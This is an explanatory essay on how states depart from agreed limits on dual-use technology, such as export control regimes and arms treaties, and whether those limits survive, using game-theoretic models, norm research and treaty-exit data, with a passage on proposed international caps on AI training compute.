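# Unilateral departure from agreed limits on dual-use technology, and whether the limits survive it

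## What are agreed limits on a dual-use technology, and what counts as departing from them?

On 30 May 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would no longer apply a stricter embargo list to China than to the Soviet bloc. Britain had agreed the stricter list with its allies, and after three weeks of talks it simply informed them of the change. Asked whether the allies would do the same, Lloyd said he expected most of them to follow, according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates.

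Britain stayed in the embargo, and Lloyd said that co-operation with the allies would continue. In later cases too, a group of states agreed to restrict something, one powerful member loosened the restriction for itself, and the rest had to decide whether to carry on. These restrictions often concern dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, lists nuclear materials, electronics, computers, lasers and propulsion systems among the goods covered, and the definition includes software as well as hardware.

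Civilian uses make these limits hard to set. A total ban would cost too much, so governments list controlled items with technical thresholds and attach conditions about the buyer and the purpose. When members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main body for coordinating nuclear export controls, consider listing a new dual-use item, they ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether controls could work, how many suppliers there are and how much ordinary trade would be affected. The result is always a compromise between control and trade, and each member has exporters who would like the limits set differently. The rules, shared lists and procedures together make up a regime, whether or not a treaty binds the members to them.

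### Supply limits and mutual limits

A supply limit is an agreement among suppliers not to sell a technology to certain buyers, or to sell it only on certain conditions. One example is the embargo that Britain loosened in 1957. A mutual limit restricts what the members themselves build, hold or do, like the caps the United States and Russia agreed on their nuclear arsenals.

When a member abandons a supply limit, the excluded buyer gets the goods and the other suppliers lose the sale. That may defeat the purpose of the limit, but the departing member has not armed itself against its partners. A member that abandons a mutual limit, however, can acquire what the others have given up. Treaty law makes some allowance for this difference. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, the other parties to a multilateral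 treaty must ordinarily agree unanimously to terminate it over one member's serious breach. But any one of them may suspend the treaty for itself if such a breach "radically changes the position of every party", a description that fits an arms limit much better than a promise not to export.

States sometimes use both kinds of limit together. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. This limit is mutual but unequal, because five members kept their weapons. Consultations on how exporters should carry out the treaty then led to the supplier groups, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

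An international cap on AI training would probably need the same pairing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes as its working case an agreement that caps the compute, or computing power, used to train an AI. A training run's total compute is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the estimate it uses, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so companies have already exceeded the proposed limit. As of October 2026, no binding cap of this kind was known to be in force between the major powers.

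Such a cap is a mutual limit because it restrains the signatories' own laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that under an American–Chinese agreement without global enforcement, somebody else would likely catch up in a couple of years. They therefore add a supply limit in the form of export controls on AI chips and on the inputs for making them. These periods are rough guesses, but the case for export controls does not depend on them, because an outsider who can buy enough chips can train past the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also lists export controls, along with chip tracking and on-site inspections, among the means of enforcing an AI agreement.

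Compliance is also hard to check because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that shutting them all off could be very costly. Inspectors would therefore have to establish what the chips are doing, which requires knowing where they are. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) outside monitored facilities. If every state able to host frontier AI development signed, which Finke considers likely, the supply limit would matter less, but somebody would still have to stop chips from leaking out of the monitored sites.

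### Treaties and informal arrangements

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and the parties must perform it in good faith. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw as the treaty's withdrawal clause allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. Without such a clause or unanimous consent, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

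The four main export control regimes work without any of this. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 participating governments, sets conditions for exports of nuclear material and equipment and of dual-use goods that could help a weapons programme. The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, coordinates export licensing to stop would-be proliferators from buying what they need to make chemical and biological weapons. The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, in 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles and drones, especially those able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The Wassenaar Arrangement, operational since 1996, covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies ran their Cold War embargo.

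As the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* explains, these regimes are neither treaties nor legally binding agreements. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal, and each government then applies the result through its own law and licensing office. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not vote on individual exports. The MTCR has no regime-wide means of checking compliance, and partners consult each other bilaterally when questions arise. Its "no-undercut" policy requires only that a partner consult before it considers exporting a listed item that another partner has refused to sell.

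A member can therefore depart from one of these regimes without breaking international law or notifying anyone. It does so as soon as an official signs an export licence that goes against the guidelines.

### Forms of departure

A departure is any act by which a member stops observing an agreed limit, whether openly or secretly, and whether or not the rules allow it. The most formal way to depart is to withdraw. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, so even a declared exit can leave a state's position in dispute. A state can also suspend a treaty, which means it stops performing its obligations while the treaty continues to exist. Russia did this in 2023 with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Suspension is supposed to be reversible,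 and where it is lawful, the parties must not do anything in the meantime that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

In other departures, the state remains a member of the regime. An exception is permission from the regime to do what its rules otherwise forbid. The best-known case is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), which the United States sought and which opened civil nuclear trade with India. Nobody broke a rule, but the limit no longer covered that trade. Reinterpretation is a member's own new reading of a rule, such as the American decision in 2020 to treat certain large drones as part of the missile regime's less restricted class. In treaty law, later practice counts towards the meaning of a text if it establishes the agreement of the parties, so one government's reading does not change the rule for the others unless they accept it. In an informal regime,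 there may be no ruling on the point, and the new reading stands for as long as the government that adopted it acts on it.

A state may also stop complying openly, which is open non-observance and roughly what Britain did in 1957, or it may stop complying in secret. Iraq, a party to the NPT, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that came to light in 1991. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, without naming Iraq, says that a large part of the effort went into buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build controlled equipment. The suppliers responded in 1992 by adopting a second set of guidelines, for dual-use goods. A violation can make a regime stricter, at least when the violator is a buyer whom the suppliers have good reason to distrust.

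Governments tend to describe their departures from a limit in the mildest terms available, and a state that wants to sell something would generally rather say it has reinterpreted a rule than broken it. Lloyd, for example, presented his announcement as a continuation of Britain's "established policy of co-operating" on controls. A safer test than the state's own description is whether it now does something that the limit, as members previously understood it, ruled out. The other members' silence also matters, because under the Vienna Convention a party that knows of a breach and acquiesces in it by its conduct can lose the right to invoke that breach later.

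A state can also strain a regime without departing from it, by blocking decisions or by adding national controls that go beyond the shared lists. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2026 that Russia has been vetoing new entries on the control lists of the three regimes it belongs to. Italy, a Western member, also blocked a decision in October 2015, when it held up India's admission to the missile regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The United States has added national controls on advanced semiconductors for China, in a series of restrictions that began in 2018, and China has added them since 2023 on critical minerals and the technology for processing them.

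A veto on updating the control list leaves the old list in force, and a government that refuses more sales than the rules require still refuses the ones it must. But an outdated list falls further behind as technology advances, and Bromley and Maletta argue that controls imposed for bargaining or retaliation weaken the trust on which cooperation depends.

### Survival, erosion and collapse

After a departure, outsiders can check whether the other members keep refusing the sales in question (or, under a mutual limit, stay below it), whether they still update the lists, and whether anyone else leaves. A regime has survived if the others still observe the limit at its previous scope and maintain it. It has eroded if it continues but its limits cover less or members observe them less. It has collapsed if the remaining members stop observing the limit, or if it formally ends and nothing replaces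 it.

Conduct deserves the most weight but is the hardest to observe. Wassenaar members keep their deliberations confidential, and governments report their refusals to one another rather than to the public. Lists and membership are easier to follow, but they can mislead. The Nuclear Suppliers Group held no regular meetings between 1978 and 1991, and anyone judging by that alone would have concluded that it was defunct, though its guidelines stayed in place throughout. Meanwhile, Iraq bought items that the list did not cover. The guidelines had survived, but their coverage had fallen behind. Under these tests that is erosion, and it did not require any supplier to depart from the guidelines.

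Limits can continue after the arrangement that set them formally ends. CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, but its members agreed to keep applying its lists nationally until they had a new arrangement, and Wassenaar followed in 1996. The purpose and targets of the limits changed, but members replaced the limits rather than abandoning them. A treaty can also remain in force after it has stopped being useful, since under the Vienna Convention it does not lapse merely because the number of parties falls below the number it needed to enter into force.

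Stagnation is even weaker evidence that a departure has eroded a regime. SIPRI (2022) found that growth in the missile regime's membership had largely stalled since the early 2000s, and attributed this to a stalemate among the partners over whom to admit. A regime can stop growing, or stop updating its lists, because of vetoes and disagreements unrelated to any departure. Blaming a departure for erosion requires some evidence that the other members changed their behaviour in response to it.

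The effect of a departure depends largely on who departs. Iceland belongs to the missile regime, but its exit would scarcely change what a foreign missile programme could buy. Here, a powerful member is one that provides a large share of the supply or can threaten the other members' security. That share has to be measured against total supply, including what states and firms not bound by the regime can provide. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* describes how China's industrial rise has opened gaps in regimes designed around an earlier set of producers, and China belongs only to the nuclear one. A large supplier's departure makes less difference where buyers can already go elsewhere. The ability to threaten matters most under a mutual limit, where a state that can build quickly can endanger the members still keeping the rules once it is free of them. Even a member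 with neither kind of power, such as Iceland, can block a decision, because decisions require consensus.

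## Why might one member's departure make the others leave too?

When a large supplier leaves a regime, the remaining members' restraint achieves less, because buyers can now turn to the supplier that left. The members have also learned something about how governments in their position behave, and they may feel less bound by a rule that a powerful state has dropped with few consequences. Any of these changes can lead another member to leave, which has the same effects on those who remain. Whether such a cascade starts depends mostly on how much the remaining members still gain by holding back, and a small model helps to show when that gain is enough to prevent one.

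### What restraint is worth to those who stay

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices in which each person does best by ignoring a restriction, whatever the others do, although everybody would be better off if all of them kept to it. With two people, this is the prisoner's dilemma. For larger groups, Schelling defined k as the smallest number of people who, by holding back, do better than if nobody did, even while others refuse to join. Members of a group of at least k may resent the free riders, who benefit without holding back, but they would be worse off if they all gave up.

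Suppose that ten suppliers agree not to sell a technology to a certain buyer. One holds 40% of supply, and the other nine split the rest equally, at about 6.7% each. Each supplier that holds back loses 3 in sales, and each supplier gains 10 times the share of supply that the group withholds. (These numbers are illustrative.) Each supplier therefore gets 10 − 3 = 7 if all ten hold back, and 0 if none do.

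If the large supplier leaves, the other nine still withhold 60% of supply, so each gets 6 − 3 = 3. That is much worse than 7 but better than 0, so the nine should keep withholding if they can decide together.

The remaining suppliers are more than enough to gain from restraint. Members neither gain nor lose when the group withholds 30% of supply. Five small suppliers control 33% and would gain a little, while four control 27% and would lose, so k, the smallest number that can gain from restraint, is five. Schelling allows a bigger member to count as several, provided that its effect on the others and their effect on it grow in the same proportion. Counted this way, the large supplier equals six small ones, and its departure cuts the group from fifteen to nine, which is still above the five needed.

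In the model, the large supplier initially has no reason to leave. It gains 4 from its own restraint and gives up 3, so leaving would reduce its total from 7 to 6. For it to leave, something must have raised the amount it gives up above 4, such as an unusually good contract or a new government with different priorities. If that amount rises to 5, the large supplier gets 5 by staying and 6 by leaving, as long as the others continue without it. They could threaten to stop too, which would leave it with nothing, but if they did stop, each of them would lose the 3 it still gets.

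### What members expect of one another

A small supplier is more tempted to sell. By holding back, it adds only 0.67 to its own benefit and gives up 3, so it gains 2.33 in any year when it sells and the others don't. In a single round it would always sell. But governments deal with one another year after year, and can make their restraint depend on what the others did before. Schmidt notes in *Damaged Relations*, a study of treaty withdrawal, that security cooperation is classically modelled as a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat.

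The harshest rule the members could adopt is that one cheat ends all restraint for good. Whether it deters anybody depends on how much a government cares about the future. Let w be the weight it puts on next year compared with this one, so that with w = 0.5 a gain of 1 next year counts as 0.5 today, and a gain of 1 the year after that as 0.25. While all ten suppliers hold back, a small supplier that keeps its word gets 7 every year, and the whole stream is worth 7 + 7w + 7w² + …, or 7/(1 − w). If it cheats, the others still withhold 14/15 of supply that year, so it gets 10 × 14/15 = 9.33 once and 0 from then on. It keeps its word if

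7/(1 − w) ≥ 9.33, which means w ≥ 1 − 7/9.33 = 0.25.

After the large supplier has gone, a small one gets 3 a year by keeping its word. By cheating it gets 10 × 8/15 = 5.33 once. The condition becomes

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5.33, which means w ≥ 1 − 3/5.33 = 0.44.

The gain from cheating is 2.33 both before and after the departure, but a government that cheats afterwards has less to lose. A government whose weight on the future is 0.35 therefore stops being a reliable partner after the departure, though nothing about that government has changed. The others can't observe this weight directly, so they have to guess it.

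The same calculation for smaller groups shows how the demands rise as more members go.

| Who still holds back | What each of them gets a year | Weight on the future needed to deter a small member |
|---|---|---|
| All ten suppliers | 7.00 | 0.25 |
| Nine small suppliers | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Eight | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Seven | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| Six | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Five | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Four | −0.33 | No weight is enough |

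The threat behind these figures is hard to believe while the group is large. The nine accept the large supplier's departure because 3 is better than 0. By the same reasoning, eight of them should accept the departure of the ninth, since they would still get 2.33 each. If members expect that tolerance, each would like to be the next to leave, and the group may shrink until only five remain. The threat is then easy to believe, because if one more leaves, the other four would do better to abandon the limits than to keep them. So a regime could erode severely without collapsing, shrinking to its smallest viable size and staying there, with each of the five getting 0.33 while every free rider outside gets 3.33.

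Members could also choose a milder punishment, such as abandoning restraint for one year and then resuming it. This threat is more believable because they lose less by carrying it out, but it deters less. To deter cheating, the weighted value of one lost year must be at least the 2.33 that a cheat gains. The weight needed is 2.33/7 = 0.33 with all ten suppliers and 2.33/3 = 0.78 after the large supplier leaves. The departure raises the required weight much more under this punishment than under the harsh one.

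So far each small supplier has assumed that the others will hold back unless somebody cheats, but in practice it may doubt them. Suppose a supplier with w = 0.6 thinks the others will keep to the limit with probability p, and otherwise will all stop at once. If it holds back alone for a year before finding out that they have stopped, it loses 2.33. With all ten in the regime, it should hold back if p × 7/0.4 − (1 − p) × 2.33 is at least p × 9.33, which means p ≥ 0.22. After the large supplier leaves, the 7 becomes 3 and the 9.33 becomes 5.33, so p must be at least 0.52.

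A departure can lower p as well as raise the level p has to reach. How much it lowers p depends on why the state left. The other governments learn little about each other if a new leader dislikes the agreement, but they learn a good deal if the large supplier left for a contract that the buyer could offer to any of them. Schmidt, drawing on earlier research, accepts that one state's exit makes further exits more likely, but also finds that the remaining members tend to defend the agreement in public. Other parties did this when the United States left the Paris climate agreement and when it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Such statements are easy to make, but they can steady expectations, and Schmidt argues that making the pledge publicly also strengthens a government's own commitment.

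One member's departure can also make cheating by the others harder to detect. Schelling notes that enforcement usually depends on whether one can monitor individual choices or only the total. If all ten suppliers are supposed to be holding back and controlled goods turn up in the buyer's factories, somebody has cheated. Once the large supplier sells openly, it is the obvious source of such goods, so a small supplier can secretly sell a little with less risk that its partners will notice. Inspections and records of individual shipments would make those sales easier to detect.

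### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The nine small suppliers gained 3 each because the large one sold only its own 40%. If the large one could instead expand to supply everything the buyer wants, the others' restraint would deny the buyer nothing. Their benefit would fall to 0 while they still lost 3 each, so they should stop restraining themselves. Schelling describes a similar case in whaling. If enough vessels hunt without limit, no number of other whalers can make themselves better off by holding back, because the unrestrained vessels will take the whales anyway.

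Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. If the large supplier can replace a fraction s of what the nine withhold, each of the nine gets 6(1 − s) − 3, which reaches 0 when s is one half, so they can tolerate substitution up to that point. How fast the departing supplier can build new capacity, and whether outside suppliers might join it, therefore matter to the nine at least as much as its market share on the day it leaves.

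Some of a regime's benefits don't depend on cutting the buyer off completely. Schelling contrasts the whalers with shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse. If enough of them pay, the light is worth having, however many others use it for free. Sharing information about suspicious buyers seems more like the lighthouse. Governments might well keep doing that after refusing to sell has become pointless, so a regime's meetings can remain useful even when its limit no longer restricts much.

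The departure may also reduce the temptation to follow. When everybody else refuses to sell, a lone seller can charge a high price. Once the large supplier is in the market, the price falls and a small supplier gives up less by staying out. If its cost of restraint drops from 3 to 2, it gets 6 − 2 = 4 by holding back and 5.33 once by cheating, so the weight it needs is 1 − 4/5.33 = 0.25, the same as before the departure. The effect would probably be weaker for a specialised product, where each firm has its own customers and a rival's sales don't bring down its price.

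The calculation also changes if the limit is mutual and the state that leaves is a military rival of the rest. The rival may use its new strength against the members that stay restrained, which reduces each one's payoff from keeping the limit by v, to 3 − v. If matching the rival would remove the danger but end the restraint, matching yields 0. The members should therefore match the rival whenever v is greater than 3, even if they would all have preferred to keep the limit together.

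If one member leaves, others that see it as a rival may leave too, so that they can match what it builds. A small state that can't match it may keep the limits and look for a protector. The danger also varies, because a state that shares a border with the rival may have far more to fear than one on another continent. If only the neighbour arms, it becomes a possible danger to its own neighbours, which can then lead them to leave as well.

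Schelling gives a harmless example with reading lamps. Everybody needs 100 watts to read, owns a 60-watt bulb, and gets half as much light from each neighbour's bulb as from their own. In a circle, each person has 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts and keeps the light on. In a line, the two people at the ends have only 90 watts. They can't read, so they switch off. That leaves the next two with 90 watts, and so on until everyone is in the dark. The same would happen in the circle if one person left. Similarly, a limit on arms, or on any capability that rivals fear in each other's hands, can collapse, starting with its most exposed members, even when the average member is still comfortable.

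### Whether members still believe that the rule binds

The model so far includes only gains and losses. Governments may also keep a rule because they think they ought to, or because they expect others to criticise them if they don't. Scholars of international relations call a shared standard of proper behaviour a norm.

The model can treat a norm as an extra penalty for cheating. Suppose a government that breaks the rule suffers a one-time embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 1. With all ten suppliers in the regime, the norm lowers the weight needed to deter a small member from 0.25 to 0.16. After the large supplier leaves, the weight needed is 0.31 if the norm survives. If the departure also persuades the other members that selling is nothing to be embarrassed about, the weight rises to the 0.44 derived above.

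Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that whether a departure has this effect depends on what the dispute is about. Governments constantly argue over whether a norm applies to a case and what it requires there, and these arguments usually make the norm more specific. Arguments over whether the norm should exist at all are more dangerous. If they persist, breaches become more common and other states stop calling them breaches. In the dispute over the whaling ban, one of the two cases they examine, the argument moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified.

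By this reasoning, a supplier that asks its partners for an exception does less harm than one that declares the limit obsolete, even if both sell the same goods to the same buyer, because by asking it acknowledges that it can't just ignore the rule. But a long run of exceptions could do much the same damage as an open challenge. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found in *International Norm Disputes* (2023) that norms stay robust under disputes about their application only if those disputes don't become permanent. The relative power of the challengers also mattered in their historical cases. In the contemporary cases, whether disputes shifted towards attacking the norm itself depended on how fair the procedures of international institutions were perceived to be.

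Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, put more weight on power. They argue that a challenge succeeds when the challengers are stronger than the defenders. After a successful challenge, in their account, a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower scope because states can reinterpret it, while a precise norm in changing surroundings dies because they can't.

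Export control lists look vulnerable under Panke and Petersohn's argument because they set exact technical thresholds for technologies that keep changing. But Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect precise norms to cause fewer disputes over how they apply, and a regime that can update its lists doesn't have to reinterpret them as technology changes. Panke and Petersohn base their argument on six illustrative cases, so it is better treated as a hypothesis about export controls than as a finding.

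The other members' response to a departure also matters. *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012), as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarise it, traced erosion to breaches that go unpunished. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann add that a breach can even strengthen a norm if the violator pleads a valid exemption or other states condemn it. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch, 2023) makes a related argument about the prohibition of torture, that violations can develop a norm through the way international institutions deal with them. So even when the remaining members have no hope of bringing the departing state back, they can say clearly that it broke the rule.

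Is a limit more likely to survive if a departing state hides what it is doing? In *death to norms* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter discusses Ryder McKeown's argument that American policy after 2001 damaged the norm against torture. She agrees with him that claiming a rule no longer applies is different from breaking it and denying the breach. If he is right that the open claim does more damage, she adds, activists who press a government to state its policy may defeat their own purpose. But she doubts his evidence, because he relies heavily on the apathy of the American public and says little about how other governments reacted. She also suggests that a violation might discredit the violator and leave the norm unharmed.

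Another reason to doubt that concealment helps a supply limit is that a secret sale protects the norm only until someone discovers it. The discovery then gives every member a reason to suspect the others. Open withdrawal under a treaty's own terms does less damage to trust between members. Schmidt notes that a state that leaves rather than cheats may even signal that it intends to follow the rules.

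Other scholars think talk of dying norms is overdone. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined four norms said to have died, namely those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should declare war. They argue that these norms became obsolete, changed or were replaced, and that a norm embedded in a larger body of rules can survive much non-compliance. Their argument about norms is persuasive, but it offers less reassurance about limits, because a norm can survive in modified form while the buyer gets the goods, and a limit has eroded if its scope shrinks in that way.

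The evidence on this route is also the least closely related to export controls. Most people feel more strongly about torture than about the permitted specifications of a machine tool, and the officials who set those specifications know they are compromises. For a technical supply limit, the loss of a norm is probably less likely to make other members leave than the loss of supply. The loss of a norm may matter more for a ban that the public understands and cares about.

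### Does a regime need a dominant state?

If a regime depended on one dominant member, that member's departure would end it whatever the others wanted. In *The World in Depression* (1973), Charles Kindleberger made the influential argument that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long partly because no country stabilised the world economy, as Britain was no longer able to and the United States was unwilling. Political scientists developed this idea into the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that open and orderly international arrangements need a dominant state, or hegemon, to create and maintain them.

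The model partly supports this, because a dominant member solves the problem of getting started. The large supplier gains 4 − 3 = 1 from restraint even if nobody joins it. A small supplier that holds back alone gets −2.33, so no small supplier wants to go first, and at least five must move together. A dominant member may also pay others to comply or punish them if they don't, but the model leaves that out.

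In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that institutions can outlast the dominance that created them. He accepted that American power had helped to build the postwar economic institutions, but said governments continue to find them useful because they provide information about what others are doing, set standards for judging it and make further agreements easier to negotiate. Keeping such an institution is also easier than building a new one, so governments that could never have created it may still have good reason to maintain it once the dominant state has weakened or lost interest.

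In the model, the nine small suppliers might never have managed to start a regime among themselves, but after the departure they inherit one that is worth 3 a year to each of them. They already have a list of controlled goods, a habit of meeting and some knowledge of one another's conduct. These make each supplier more confident that the others will keep to the limits, and each needs more of that confidence once a member has left.

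Keohane's reply is weaker where the dominant state can supply the whole market or threaten the members who stay. Good information doesn't help the nine if the buyer can get everything from the tenth. They might leave sooner because they would learn sooner that their restraint achieves nothing. Keohane was also writing mainly about economic cooperation among rich countries, where a state that loses a trade dispute rarely has to fear for its survival. I expect his argument to hold best for supply limits with many suppliers, and worst for arms limits between two or three rivals.

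### What the model leaves out

The model treats each supplier as a single decision-maker with one set of costs and benefits. In a real government, the lost sales fall on a few exporters who know exactly what they have lost, while the benefit is spread over a public that may never have heard of the limit. When a foreign competitor starts selling, those exporters gain a strong argument against the limit, because the buyer gets the goods anyway and the limit only affects who makes the sale.

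New leaders also bring new preferences, and Schmidt cites research finding that this affects how states comply with treaties. If an election lowers a government's weight on the future from 0.5 to 0.35, the government still complies while all ten suppliers are in the regime, but it cheats once the large supplier has left.

An international regime can change its members' domestic politics. Schelling described ice hockey players who chose not to wear helmets, partly out of vanity, but wouldn't have minded a league rule requiring them. A trade ministry may be in a similar position. It can tell exporters that its commitment to the regime leaves it no choice, and it may be glad of the excuse. That excuse is less convincing after a powerful member has shown that the commitment can be dropped.

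Side payments could prevent some departures. When the large supplier's cost rises to 5, it gains only 1 by leaving, while the nine others lose 4 each, or 36 in all. They could keep it in the regime by paying it slightly more than 1 a year, about 0.11 each. In practice, each would prefer the others to pay, and members would learn from a payment to one of them that threatening to leave is profitable. A dominant state may also have been rewarding small members for their restraint with aid or access to its technology. If so, its departure may end those rewards as well as remove its share of supply, and the figure of 3 for those who remain would then be too optimistic.

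Members can also be wrong about one another. The supplier with a weight of 0.6 needed 22% confidence in the others to keep to the limit before the departure and 52% after it. Suppose a false report of secret sales lowers its confidence to 40%. With all ten suppliers in the regime, it still keeps to the limit. After the large supplier has left, this supplier starts selling, even if every remaining partner would have kept to the limit, and its sales then give those partners a real reason to doubt one another. The opposite mistake is possible too. Members who wrongly believe that their partners are holding back may go on refusing sales for years after the limit has stopped working.

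## How often do states leave agreements, and what follows?

States rarely leave a multilateral treaty while the others stay in. In the United Nations' records for 1945 to 2010, Schmidt counted 572 such exits and 74,255 ratifications across 2,579 treaties, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. The exits came from 222 treaties, about one in twelve.

Raw counts of exits are higher. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer found more than 1,500 exits from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, and Schmidt started with 1,430 before removing those that states had coordinated. For example, governments together left GATT, an older trade agreement, and joined the World Trade Organization, which replaced it. Greece left several economic agreements in 1981 because it was joining the European Economic Community, which was already a party to them.

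### What leaving costs the state that leaves

To test whether exit damages later cooperation, Schmidt counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other governments ratified each year. That number might fall for reasons unrelated to the exit, so the study uses a difference-in-differences method to compare members of the abandoned treaty with states outside it.

Suppose state C leaves a treaty whose other members are A and B. Before the exit, A and B each joined C in an average of 1.5 other treaties. Afterwards the average was 0.5, a drop of 1. Over the same period, the average for four states outside the treaty fell from 1 to 0.5. Their drop of 0.5 is a guide to what would have happened to A and B without the exit, so the exit accounts for the other 0.5 of A and B's drop.

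Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar trade, power, levels of democracy and treaty ties with the leaver. Over the seven years after an exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver than this comparison predicts. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The 7.9% figure also appears in the abstract of the published version, and Schmidt's summary of the article gives it as 7–8%.

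If relations had already been worsening, the drop should have started before the exit. Schmidt checked this by treating each state as if it had left two years earlier, and found no such drop. The members may still have differed from the outsiders in ways the matching missed, such as how much they valued the treaty.

Non-members did not reduce their cooperation with states that left. After France left the agreement on NATO forces in 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with it for several years, while the Soviet ambassador said his government would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to be welcoming, but a supplier that leaves an export regime may also find that its customers, which were never members, don't mind its departure.

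von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, expect wider damage. They argue that leaving an international organisation can reduce the trust of market analysts and other states generally. Schmidt's results suggest that, at least for treaties, the damage mostly stays among the members.

Leaving a treaty on one subject can harm cooperation on others. Schmidt grouped economic and security treaties together, because an exit from either directly leaves the other members worse off, and compared them with human rights and environmental treaties. Exits from economic and security treaties harmed cooperation on human rights and the environment substantially more than the reverse. But only 9 of the 222 first exits were from security treaties, against 121 from economic ones, so the finding is mostly about economic agreements. The spillover also shrank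 when Schmidt dropped treaties that belonged to both groups.

The harm was greater when a major power left. Even so, a few dozen missing ratifications seem a minor drawback for a government that wants a strategic technology badly enough to leave.

### Whether the others follow

In Schmidt's data, 350 exits came after another state had already left the same treaty. Schmidt regards exits as contagious, so the main analysis is based on first exits.

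von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, are more sceptical. Working mainly from news reports, they found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, with no recent increase. In most of them, one state had one particular grievance and nobody followed. They make an exception for economically or politically powerful members, whose exit does make further exits more likely. The two views are compatible, because where exits are so rare, the first could double the chance of a second and most would still be solitary.

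*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) uses the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) as its example of contagion. Britain left in 2012, and Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia followed over the next five years. The United States, an even larger member, had announced its departure in 1995, taking a quarter of the budget with it. According to the paper, UNIDO then cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of those reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. Britain and Denmark thus helped to hold the organisation together in the 1990s but later left it, and the size of the departing member can't by itself explain the different outcomes.

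Britain's exit from UNIDO may not have caused the eight that followed. Canada left three other organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s, and similar budget pressure could have led several UNIDO members to leave independently. Such shared causes are common. After the International Whaling Commission agreed a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, Canada and others left, followed later by Iceland and Japan. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute these exits to the moratorium, which frustrated each of the whaling states, rather than to states following one another. Between 1949 and 1952, Eastern European governments left a series of global organisations as the Cold War divided Europe.

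Distinguishing contagion from a shared cause requires knowing what the later leavers wanted before the first one left, not just when each withdrew. A government that had been complaining for years might have left anyway. If a government had been content and began complaining only when the first leaver's money or market disappeared, contagion is the better explanation.

A state that announces its departure may also stay, or leave and later return. By some calculations, states never carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for itself and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. About half of the states that leave an organisation eventually return. In the model of the ten suppliers, the possibility of a return would give the other nine a further reason to keep to the limits,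 since the benefits of restraint would recover if the tenth came back.

### Whether the organisation survives

More than a third of international organisations have ended, though many had successors, according to research by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise. Small, young organisations with broad mandates were the most vulnerable, as were those that met a shock such as a world war. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count an organisation as ended only if nothing replaced or absorbed it, which is close to what collapse means for a regime. By that standard, 136 of the 532 organisations in their data ended between 1909 and 2014.

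Only 7% of the organisations that ended had a member withdraw beforehand, and only about 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's end at any later point.

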